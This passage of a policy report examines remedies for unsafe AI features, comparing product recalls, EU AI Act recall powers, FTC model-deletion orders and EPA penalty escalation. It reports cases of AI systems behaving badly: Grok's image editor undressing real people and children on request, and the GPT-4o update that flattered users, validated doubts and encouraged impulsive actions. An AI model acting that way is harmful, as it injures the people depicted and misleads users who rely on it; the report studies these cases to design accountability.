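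The import ban applied to new watches. People who had bought theirs before January 2024 kept the original function.

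## Recalls and forced corrections

A recall requires a company to repair, replace, refund or withdraw a product it has already supplied. Unlike an import ban, it can help people who were using the product before anyone noticed the problem.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does the same for vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices. All three can order a recall, but companies nearly always agree to one first.

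### From the defect report to closure

A recall usually starts with a report from the company. Anyone who makes, imports or sells a consumer product must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests the product could seriously injure people. Under the CPSC's *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021), a company that is unsure normally has up to ten working days to investigate, and it must report even if it has not found the cause. The CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by examining its complaints and test results with due care. Carmakers must report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, and medical device makers within ten working days of starting a correction or removal meant to reduce a health risk.

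A product can be defective even if it works as designed, and the CPSC also considers foreseeable misuse. Under that test, xAI could not settle the question by arguing that users make the pictures and Grok is only a tool.

The agency then assesses the risk. The CPSC puts a hazard in Class A if death or grievous injury is likely, or serious injury very likely. Classes B and C cover lesser dangers. The FDA has a similar scale from Class I, the most serious, to Class III, while NHTSA does not rank recalls by severity. A company can skip this step at the CPSC by joining its "Fast-Track" programme, in which staff make no preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. In return, the company must stop selling the product immediately. In 2018 it also had to be ready to start the recall within 20 working days of its first report, according to an archived CPSC page. Giving up an official finding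 for a faster recall seems reasonable when the company admits the problem.

The next step is to choose a remedy. For consumer products this is usually a refund, repair or replacement, though the CPSC also lists recalls in which owners are only told to throw the product away or follow new instructions. Carmakers nearly always choose repair. The FDA distinguishes a "correction", which fixes a device where it is, from a "removal", which takes it away. A hospital can often keep using a scanner after a correction, much as the rest of an app can stay available while one AI feature is repaired.

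The company must then tell people. Carmakers have to write to owners within 60 days of filing their report, even if no repair is ready, and write again when one is. The CPSC approves the wording of notices and insists on the word "recall" in the headline. It expects companies to use that word for any safety change to a product people have already bought, including an update.

After the announcement, companies send the CPSC monthly progress reports, and CPSC staff can inspect the company or visit customers. Carmakers report to NHTSA quarterly for two years and then annually for three. A company that believes it has removed as many products as possible can ask the CPSC to stop monitoring. A recall can therefore close before every product has been fixed, and selling a recalled product remains illegal.

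Monitoring of recalls is often incomplete. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reviewed Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020. Only 61% of the companies had filed more than three quarters of their monthly reports, and the CPSC did not keep a central record of which companies were late.

### How many products get fixed

*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gave an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed CPSC recalls. But this includes goods that manufacturers and shops still had in stock, which are easy to find. Kids In Danger (2017), an American child-safety group that attended the same workshop, put the rate below 10% for products already in customers' hands. It also pointed out that recalls with poor results tend to stay open longer, so the figures leave many of them out. On the other hand, some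 people throw a dangerous product away without telling anyone, and the correction rate doesn't count them.

Vehicle recalls do better because carmakers can trace most owners. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls from 2010 to 2022. The major manufacturers had fixed 61% of the recalled vehicles by the fifth quarterly report, a little over a year after the repair became available. NHTSA relies on the manufacturers' own figures and cannot verify them.

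Owners are much less likely to have a recalled car repaired when the repair is delayed. They had about 80% of vehicles repaired when carmakers offered a repair within 60 days, but only about 50% when it took more than a year to arrive. Some of this gap may reflect the kinds of defect that take longest to fix, but owners also lose interest or sell the car. Older cars are also less likely to be repaired. Mercedes-Benz fixed only 12% of the vehicles in its Takata airbag recall, which involved many old cars and a shortage of parts, compared with 70% in its other recalls.

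Nearly all of these difficulties come from having to find the product and persuade its owner to act. A company that can change the product remotely avoids most of them.

### Tesla's recalls by remote update

In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall when it sent cars an update that helped them detect the lights of emergency vehicles. In the agency's view, an update that fixes a safety defect is a recall, even if no owner has to visit a garage. A recall puts the defect on the public record and requires the company to report whether the update has reached every car. Without such a rule, a company could fix a dangerous feature without the public learning of the danger.

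In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software could let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs. Tesla disabled that function by remote update and left the rest of the software working. A year later, it recalled about 363,000 cars because the same software could make them exceed speed limits or behave unpredictably at junctions.

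The largest of these recalls, in December 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, the agency opened its investigation on 13 August 2021, 28 months before the recall.

NHTSA examined 956 crashes for *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside about half because the evidence was insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In another 111, drivers accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering and left the road, and in 145, cars left the road on wet or otherwise slippery surfaces. At least 13 fatal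 crashes involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers' confidence but did too little to keep them attentive.

Tesla accepted in its report that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". On its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised owners more alerts and controls at no cost. The update made visual warnings more prominent and the steering function simpler to turn on and off. It also added checks on the driver, particularly away from motorways and near traffic lights, and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to AutoInformed.

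The update reached almost all the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 90% had been fixed by the first quarterly report and 98.4% by the fifth, compared with an average of 61% for vehicle recalls. By January 2026, only 23,728 cars still lacked the update.

However, a high completion rate shows only that cars received the update. In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was good enough. It had learned of 20 more crashes of the same kinds, and its own tests of updated cars had raised concerns. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

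NHTSA did not publish crash rates for the periods before and after the update, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that it failed. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion. But the optional controls are a weakness, since the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably also the most likely to turn them off.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining a software fix for violations involving school buses and Waymo's driverless cars. CBT News reported that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

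Remote repairs have ended other cases without such doubts. NHTSA closed its inquiry into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas after a software recall for voltage and circuit-board problems, according to Quartz (2026). It also closed a case about a feature that lets owners move their cars by phone. It had linked the feature to about 100 minor crashes and no injuries. The case covered nearly 2.6 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

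Fixes for most unsafe AI features are harder to test than a fix for power steering. An engineer can test whether steering still fails at a certain voltage, but it is much harder to test whether millions of drivers using Autopilot will pay attention, or whether an image tool will refuse every harmful request that users think of.

NHTSA's investigations are also slow compared with software releases. A chatbot company might replace its model many times in the roughly four years NHTSA spent investigating unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles. The agency opened that inquiry in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

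### Recall powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly allows authorities to recall AI systems. It defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, which is broad enough to cover software. A "withdrawal" prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished tools such as chatbots. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce it. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter period.

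If the company fails to act adequately, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable steps too, so a single national regulator can start a recall across the EU.

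Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and often power many different apps. The Commission, working through its AI Office, can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Any request must be necessary and appropriate, but the article sets no further test for a recall. A provider that ignores a request can be fined. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider makes in those talks.

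Article 79 is usually the better tool for an embedded feature. Recalling a general-purpose model would disable every app that depends on it, including those with good safeguards. Under Article 79, an authority could restrict just one aspect of a system. If the same company built both the model and the system, as xAI did with Grok, the AI Office also has a market surveillance authority's powers over the system.

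By early December 2026 there were no public reports of anyone using either article to restrict or recall AI. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which would give national authorities much more to enforce, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also warns that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action against AI agents. The new EU ban on nudification tools may provide an earlier test, because it gives authorities a specific rule to enforce.

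### A recall procedure for an AI feature

Neither article sets out a full recall procedure like the CPSC's. Most of that procedure would work for an embedded AI feature, though some steps would need changes. For an image editor like Grok's, it might look like this:

| Step | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Defect report | The company tells the regulator within a day of learning that the tool undresses real people on request |
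| Risk class | The regulator puts sexual images of real people or children in the top class and clumsy edits in the lowest |
| Remedy | The company adds a filter, restores an earlier model, switches the tool off or refunds subscribers |
| Notice | The company tells users what went wrong and contacts people it can identify in the images |
| Monitoring | The company reports how much harmful output the tool still produces |
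| Closure | The regulator agrees that the fix works and ends the reporting |

The duty to report could have made the most difference in the Grok case. Under a rule like the CPSC's, xAI would have had at most a couple of weeks to investigate and report the problem that a Bellingcat researcher noticed in May 2025, more than six months before the image-editing surge. Staff would have had to decide what to do when there were only a few bad pictures rather than millions.

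Chatbots produce faulty answers all the time, so a duty to report every one would send regulators more reports than they could read. The duty would therefore need a threshold, such as a repeatable way of producing a serious harm. A legislature would also have to add harms to privacy and dignity, because the current American definitions centre on injury and illness.

Product recalls mainly protect customers, but the people whom Grok digitally undressed often had no dealings with xAI. A refund would not help them, and they might not know that the pictures existed. X could have traced many of them, because users often asked Grok to edit photographs that these people had posted from their own accounts. A notice about such a picture may cause distress, so it should not include the picture. It should explain how to have copies removed and how to preserve evidence.

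Regulators would also have to monitor how often the harm recurs, rather than the completion rate. When the model runs on the company's servers, a fix can reach every user at once, so the completion rate would be close to 100% even if the fix were useless.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

Companies already carry out something like a recall when an update goes wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

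Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT stayed online throughout. The rollback was far quicker than any of the physical recalls described above, and users did not have to do anything.

OpenAI said on 2 May that its automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, but that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off". It launched the update anyway, without a specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

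The rollback shows that a company can replace a faulty model within days when it wants to. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the faulty version were making money. OpenAI decided for itself how serious the problem was, which remedy to use and when the case was over, and nobody outside the company had to confirm that the restored version was safe.

An earlier version may have the same defect in a milder form. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT running on GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the allegation remains unproven. But a regulator should not assume that the version before the complaints is safe to restore.

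### What a rollback cannot reach

Restoring an earlier model changes what the feature does from then on, but it does not remove pictures that people have already saved, posted or sent. In the Grok case, many of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X a day after the company announced its main restrictions.

A company can do more about copies on its own service. It can search for posts that its tool generated and delete them, then compute a digital fingerprint of each picture to detect later uploads. Other platforms can use the same fingerprints. Cropping or altering a picture can defeat some of these systems, and they rarely cover private messages or people's own devices. Since May 2026 American law has also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Relying on requests leaves victims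 to find each copy, which is a good reason to make the company search as part of a recall.

Downloaded model weights are even harder to recall, because the developer no longer controls the copies. In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Copies remained available because others had been downloading, adapting and republishing the model for almost two years. An authority could still order websites to stop hosting it, but this would only make the model harder to find.

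The value of a recall depends heavily on whether the company decides before release to keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights. It can at least partly reverse a mistake in a model it hosts, but if it publishes the weights, it has to rely mostly on testing before release. A recall also doesn't take back any of the advertising, subscriptions or attention that the feature brought in.

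### Ordered deletion of models and data

The most severe forced correction requires the company to destroy the model as well as the data used to build it. The FTC has ordered this in several cases, usually because the company obtained the data unlawfully. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer hand over profits.

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The better-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photographs to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to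 businesses. The settlement required the company to delete the pictures from closed accounts and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete models and other products derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. The Rite Aid settlement applied the same remedy to a system whose use had harmed people.

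Ordering a company to delete a model can deter misconduct when a regulator cannot impose a fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and Everalbum paid nothing, but losing the model took away part of what it had gained. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order for that reason, noting that earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data.

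How much deletion harms a company depends on whether it can replace the deleted model. Everalbum had already closed its photo app, Ever, and under its new name, Paravision, it said its latest face-recognition model did not use Ever customers' data. The order therefore probably did little to disrupt its business. Deletion would only briefly delay a company that could cheaply retrain a model without the disputed data, but a small developer with only one model might have to close.

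Deletion can also be far out of proportion to the violation. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, an American law professor, points out that an order may destroy an entire model even if the unlawful data contributed almost nothing to it. A company might train a general-purpose model on billions of pages and pictures, only a tiny share of them unlawful. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how blameworthy the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause and whether a narrower order would work.

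A more basic criticism is that deletion does not repair the harm. It doesn't compensate a shopper whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly followed, or remove every copy of a picture that has spread online. Christina Lee, another legal scholar, argues that deletion is often a poor remedy, whether the reason for it is how the company built the model or how people used it. Because many companies may build on one model, destroying it can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong, while those most to blame face little penalty.

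Critics are right that deleting a model does not compensate the people it harmed, but the same is true of most recalls. Replacing a faulty airbag does nothing for someone it has already injured, who needs damages. Deletion is meant to stop a company from using something it should not have, and should be judged mainly on whether it does so. The criticism is stronger if an authority accepts deletion as a substitute for paying victims. Deletion may also make victims' claims harder to prove, because the model and its records are evidence. A court can avoid this by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy until the lawsuits end.

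Deleting the model behind Grok's image editor would have been excessive if a filter could stop the harmful requests, since the model also made harmless pictures. The case for deletion would be much stronger if xAI had trained the model on unlawful sexual images, or if no filter worked reliably in testing. Even then, an authority would have trouble checking that the company had kept no copy. The FTC usually relies on a sworn statement from the company, which at least exposes the signer to punishment if it is false.

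## Fines that remove the gain and rise with repetition

A recall lets the company keep whatever its feature earned before the repair. A fine can take that money away, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has spent decades working out how large such fines should be. The EPA and an AI regulator face much the same problem, because a company can often save money or win customers by leaving out safeguards.

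### How the EPA calculates a penalty

Under EPA's *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984), staff first estimate what the company gained by breaking the law. They add an amount for the seriousness of the breach, then adjust the total for the company's conduct and finances. The adjusted figure is the government's target in settlement talks. If the case goes to court, the government asks for the legal maximum.

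The gain often comes from delayed spending. A factory that puts off buying pollution equipment will still have to buy it eventually, but it can use the money for something else in the meantime. As a rule of thumb, the EPA values this at 5% of the delayed cost for each year of delay. If a factory installs $2 million of equipment three years late, its benefit is:

$2,000,000 × 5% × 3 = $300,000

The factory has also permanently avoided the cost of running the equipment. If that would have been $100,000 a year, it has saved $300,000 before tax. Because it could have deducted those costs from its taxable profits, the after-tax saving at a rate of 21% is $237,000. This brings the total benefit to $537,000.

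The rule of thumb is too rough when the company disputes the figure, so staff then normally use a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit". It compares the cost of complying on time with the cost of complying late, allowing for the return the company could have earned on the money. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists what staff must enter, including the dates of the breach and of compliance, the cost of complying, and the date the company will pay the penalty, since a later payment costs the company less.

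Some companies gain sales as well as save costs by breaking the law, for example by selling a banned pesticide or removing the emission controls from customers' cars. In these cases, the EPA estimates the net profit from sales the company would not have made if it had obeyed the law. Such violations are the closest match to an unsafe AI feature, which may attract users because it has few limits.

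The gravity amount is more subjective. Staff consider the harm the breach did or could have done, how important the broken rule is to the whole scheme, and sometimes the size of the company. For pollution, they look at how much the company released, how toxic it was, where it went and for how long. Poor record-keeping can count as a grave breach if the records are the only evidence of what the company did.

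Staff can then raise or lower the gravity amount for wilfulness, cooperation, past breaches and ability to pay. They can usually change it by up to 20% for wilfulness on their own authority, and by more in unusual cases. A company gets no discount for not knowing the law. If the gravity amount for the late equipment is $200,000 and staff add 20% because managers knew about the hazard, the total penalty is $777,000.

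These adjustments normally don't change the benefit amount. According to EPA's 2005 notice *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance*, a penalty should at least recapture what the company gained. The 1984 framework allows staff to settle for less if the benefit is below about $10,000, if they would probably not win that amount in court, or if paying would close a plant that the public has good reason to keep open. It also warns against giving the impression that breaking environmental law is a way to save a failing business.

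However, recapturing the benefit is enough to deter a company only if the company is certain to pay. If the chance of paying is one half, the gravity amount must be at least as large as the benefit. The framework suggests raising the gravity amount where breaches are widespread, but staff do not routinely divide the benefit by the chance of catching the company. In the example, the $777,000 penalty would deter the factory only if it expected a more than 69% chance of having to pay.

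### High-priority violators

The EPA also scrutinizes plants more closely when they commit "high-priority violations" of air pollution law. *Revision of U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Enforcement Response Policy* (Brooks, 2014) set out the current criteria, which include building a major plant without the required permit, exceeding certain emission limits for at least seven days, and monitoring failures that seriously interfere with enforcement. The responsible agency, usually a state agency, has to notify the plant within 45 days and should take formal action within 180. If it has not done so after 24 months, the EPA's national office considers whether to step in.

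Before 2014, the criteria explicitly included breaches by "chronic or recalcitrant" violators. The status was never only for repeat offenders, because a single serious breach could be enough.

An oil refinery in Texas shows how high-priority violator status works. The refinery received the status in 2011, when a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals after some earlier minor breaches. In 2012 it had another minor release, similar to the earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

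The example comes from Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a working paper that the three economists later published in revised form. They also calculated how the EPA and state agencies treated plants of each status between 2007 and 2013:

| Status of the plant | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Chance of a fine in a quarter | Average fine per quarter, counting those with none |
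|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

High-priority violators are fined more partly because they commit worse breaches. But the status itself is a burden, and a plant can leave it only by resolving every outstanding violation.

### What escalation achieves

Blundell and colleagues studied how much this escalation achieves, using records on 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries. In their model, a plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control or keep risking inspections and fines. They inferred the cost of each option to the plants from the plants' actual choices, then simulated what the same plants would do under different systems of fines.

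Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) found that if regulators fined all violators at the same rate and collected the same total, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its present level without raising fines for repeat violators, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines.

Escalation works in the model because plants have different compliance costs, which regulators can't see. Plants that can fix the problem cheaply do so while their fines are still low. Those with higher costs wait, but eventually they also invest to avoid staying in high-priority status, so few plants pay the heavy fines. Under a flat fine that raises the same total, plants with high costs have much less reason to invest, and many stay in violation. In the working paper, which has slightly different headline figures, switching to the flat fine raises the share of plants in high-priority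 status from 1.3% to 30%.

Making fines rise more steeply would add little. In the working paper, doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%. Setting each violating plant's fine equal to the extra damage it does, as textbook economics recommends, cut the damage by 13%, but regulators had to collect about 180 times as much in fines.

These figures come from a simulation and depend heavily on how much plants differ. When Blundell and colleagues assumed in the working paper that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation increased the damage by only about 21%. The simulation also removed the other burdens of high-priority status, such as bad publicity, so the result does not measure the effect of rising fines alone. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, but the simulation is still much better evidence than the few direct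 tests of the enforcement pyramid.

### How one fine affects other plants

A fine can also change the behaviour of companies that did not pay it. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their releases of two common water pollutants every month, so the economists could see what happened after a regulator fined a mill.

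Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. Nearly all of this came from the regulator's reputation. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, and the effect of reputation fell to about 27% in the second year. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine.

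Whether there was a fine mattered more than its size. A fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1%. Other research is divided. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, reports that some statistical work on crime finds that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, while laboratory experiments find the opposite.

The fall of two thirds started from a low level, with just over 2% of mills in violation in an average month. The mills reported the data themselves. Shimshack and Ward compared reports made with and without an inspector present and found no sign of cheating, though this could not rule out mills that cleaned up just for the visit.

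Paper mills in one state use similar technology and answer to the same regulator, so when one is fined, the others can easily imagine being next. The effect would probably be weaker among AI companies that think their product or their relationship with the government is different. But it still gives regulators a good reason to publish their fines and explain which design decisions led to them.

### American enforcement since 2025

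Escalation and reputation both depend on a regulator that keeps using its powers. The figures in EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) are encouraging. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the agency concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years, and assessed over $652 million in civil penalties.

One case, against the truck maker Hino, accounts for $525 million of that total. Hino had falsified emissions data, concealed software that affected emission controls, and imported more than 105,000 engines that broke the rules. It also received a criminal fine of over $521 million and had to forfeit $1 billion. The civil penalties in the other cases average about $60,000.

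*Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026), by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, reports that the government filed 16 civil suits against polluters in the first year of President Trump's second term, compared with 67 in President Biden's first year. Of the 40 court cases the government settled, 33 had begun under earlier administrations. The EPA settled more cases outside court than it did under Biden, but only half of them included a penalty, down from 59%.

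Both sets of figures can be right, because the EPA counts cases it has finished and the group counts those the government has started. New lawsuits are the better guide to what a company should expect next. In Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, an agency official replied that critics have "a preconceived narrative" and wrongly assume that economic growth and enforcement are incompatible. Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* traces the decline to 2010, though it calls the latest drop unprecedented.

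The Environmental Integrity Project also found 697 facilities with high-priority air violations that were more than 34 months old in January 2026. Those violations predate Trump's return to office, so escalation was already failing at some plants under Biden.

In December 2025 the EPA's acting head of enforcement, Pritzlaff (2025), told staff in *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* to begin with whatever would bring a company into compliance fastest, such as training or technical help. They can still go straight to formal enforcement in emergencies and against knowing, repeated breaches. This resembles the lower steps of the enforcement pyramid, but with only 16 lawsuits in a year, the threat of tougher enforcement is less believable.

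Political pressure makes regulators reluctant to punish. Shimshack and Ward (2018) note that sanctions indirectly cause regulators substantial difficulty because communities, industries and politicians object. A system of graduated remedies that needs few heavy fines is easier to sustain under this pressure, provided companies still expect the regulator to impose them when needed.

### The legal maximums for AI features

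European and British laws tie the largest fines to a company's revenue, while American federal law mostly sets an amount for each violation. The last column shows the annual revenue at which a company's maximum fine reaches 50 million in that law's currency.

| Law and type of breach | Maximum fine | Penalty for continued disobedience | Revenue needed for a maximum of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
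| EU Digital Services Act: breach of a platform's duties | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, per day | €833 million |
| EU AI Act: practices the Act bans outright | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No daily penalty in the Act as adopted | €714 million |
| EU AI Act: most other duties, including those for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No daily penalty in the Act as adopted | €1.67 billion |
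| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Ofcom can add a daily amount | £500 million |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act: breach of an order or of certain rules | $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate | Each day of disobeying an order can count as a separate violation | No link to revenue |

The AI Act caps fines for small companies at the lower of its two limits instead of the higher. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform that gives the European Commission misleading information can be fined up to 1% of its turnover.

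None of the European or British laws sets a fixed increase for a second offence. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must consider whether a breach has recurred, and under the AI Act, authorities consider earlier fines and any financial benefit from the breach. Regulators can therefore follow the EPA's approach, but a company can't calculate in advance how much more a repeat offence would cost.

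The United States has a cruder form of escalation. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a privacy order from 2012. Platforms that break the 48-hour rule on removing intimate images face the same penalty per violation, but that rule does not cover designing a tool that makes such images.

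State laws also allow smaller penalties, such as the $2,500 per wilful violation that Virginia is seeking over Grok. California's law on the most capable AI models allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's, as signed in December 2025, raises the maximum from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The California and New York laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and would seldom apply to an image editor.

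Actual fines are often far below the maximum. On 4 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of a pornography site £730,000, of which £700,000 was for having no age checks and £30,000 was for not answering a legally binding request for information. The total is about 4% of the £18 million that Ofcom can impose on even a small company. The site introduced age checks at around the same time, but the investigation may have prompted this before anyone knew the size of the fine.

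### Would the maximum deter a release?

Suppose an unsafe AI feature earns a company €20 million, and leaving out the safeguards saves another €5 million. The company gains €25 million and sees a one-in-two chance of being caught and fined. By the earlier formula, the fine must satisfy:

½ × F > €25 million, so F > €50 million

Under the EPA's method, the €50 million fine would consist of €25 million for the company's economic benefit and €25 million for gravity, meaning the seriousness of the breach. Even a 10% discount on the gravity amount for cooperation would reduce the fine to €47.5 million, which is low enough that the company would release the feature. Discounts are still useful if they persuade companies to report their own breaches, because self-reporting raises the chance of a fine.

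The legal maximums are high enough for a large platform. Under the Digital Services Act, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €120 million. Quartz reported that the Commission fined X the same amount in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. But a company will base its decision on the fine it expects. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, only a company with a turnover above €8.3 billion would expect to pay more than €50 million.

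A total cap of €30 million, like the combined cap on the penalties in the Amsterdam order, would be too low to remove the gain. With a 50% chance of paying the full amount, the company would expect to pay €15 million against a gain of €25 million, leaving it €10 million ahead. The release would stop being worthwhile only if the company saw more than an 83% chance of paying the full €30 million. The Amsterdam penalties were never meant to remove the gain alone, because they punish disobedience to the order rather than the original release.

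Escalation could make up the difference. Being caught could also put the company into a status like the EPA's, with more testing and heavier fines for its next features, but to deter the breach, that status would have to cost the company at least another €20 million. Closer scrutiny also reduces the fine needed next time. If it raised the chance of being caught to 80%, a fine of just over €31 million would deter the same breach.

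A low first fine is riskier for an AI feature than for a factory. A factory may pollute for years, so a regulator can fine a first breach lightly and still prevent most of the harm, but the surge in Grok's images was largely over within two weeks.

### Growth, data and publicity as gains

The example assumes that everyone knows what the feature earned. Subscriptions are fairly easy to count, but a free feature may be worth more for the users, data and attention it brings. If these were worth another €10 million in the example, the fine would have to exceed €70 million.

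The gain should also be measured against what a safe version would have earned. If a safe version would have earned €12 million, the unsafe one brought in only €8 million more and saved €5 million on safeguards, for a gain of €13 million. The fine then has to exceed €26 million, about half the original figure.

To value the growth a feature brought, an authority could estimate how many users joined because of it and stayed, then multiply that number by what the company normally spends on advertising to gain a lasting user. At €30 each, 100,000 such users would be worth €3 million. The authority should not add all the revenue those users will bring in, since that would largely count the same gain twice.

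Deciding which users came because of the feature is harder. X had record engagement in January, but that doesn't show which users the feature attracted. If a company launches a feature in some countries before others, or blocks it in a few, an authority can compare growth between them. Countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison would give a range rather than an exact number.

People's prompts and uploaded photographs can help a company improve its models. An authority could value them at what it would cost to license similar material, but there may be no market for private photographs. Ordering the company to delete them and any models trained on them may be simpler than valuing them.

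Publicity is the most doubtful of the three gains. A scandal can bring a chatbot millions of curious visitors while driving away advertisers and business customers. An authority that counted only the visitors would overstate the gain.

A company's forecast from before the launch may be the best evidence of the gains a fine should remove. Deterrence depends on what managers expected to gain when they made the decision, even if the feature later fell short. Companies might respond by writing less down, so a regulator could require large platforms to record the expected benefits of a new AI feature alongside their assessment of its risks.

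Any estimate of the gain will still be partly guesswork. The EPA accepts this for profits from illegal sales, where its staff sometimes rely more on expertise than on verifiable data. It also expects companies to justify any reduction they request on grounds such as cooperation. Under a similar rule for AI features, the authority could start from a reasonable estimate and leave the company, which has the records, to show that it is too high. The company would need a real chance to do so, because an inflated estimate could discourage useful features as well as unsafe ones.

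## Limits on growth and new launches

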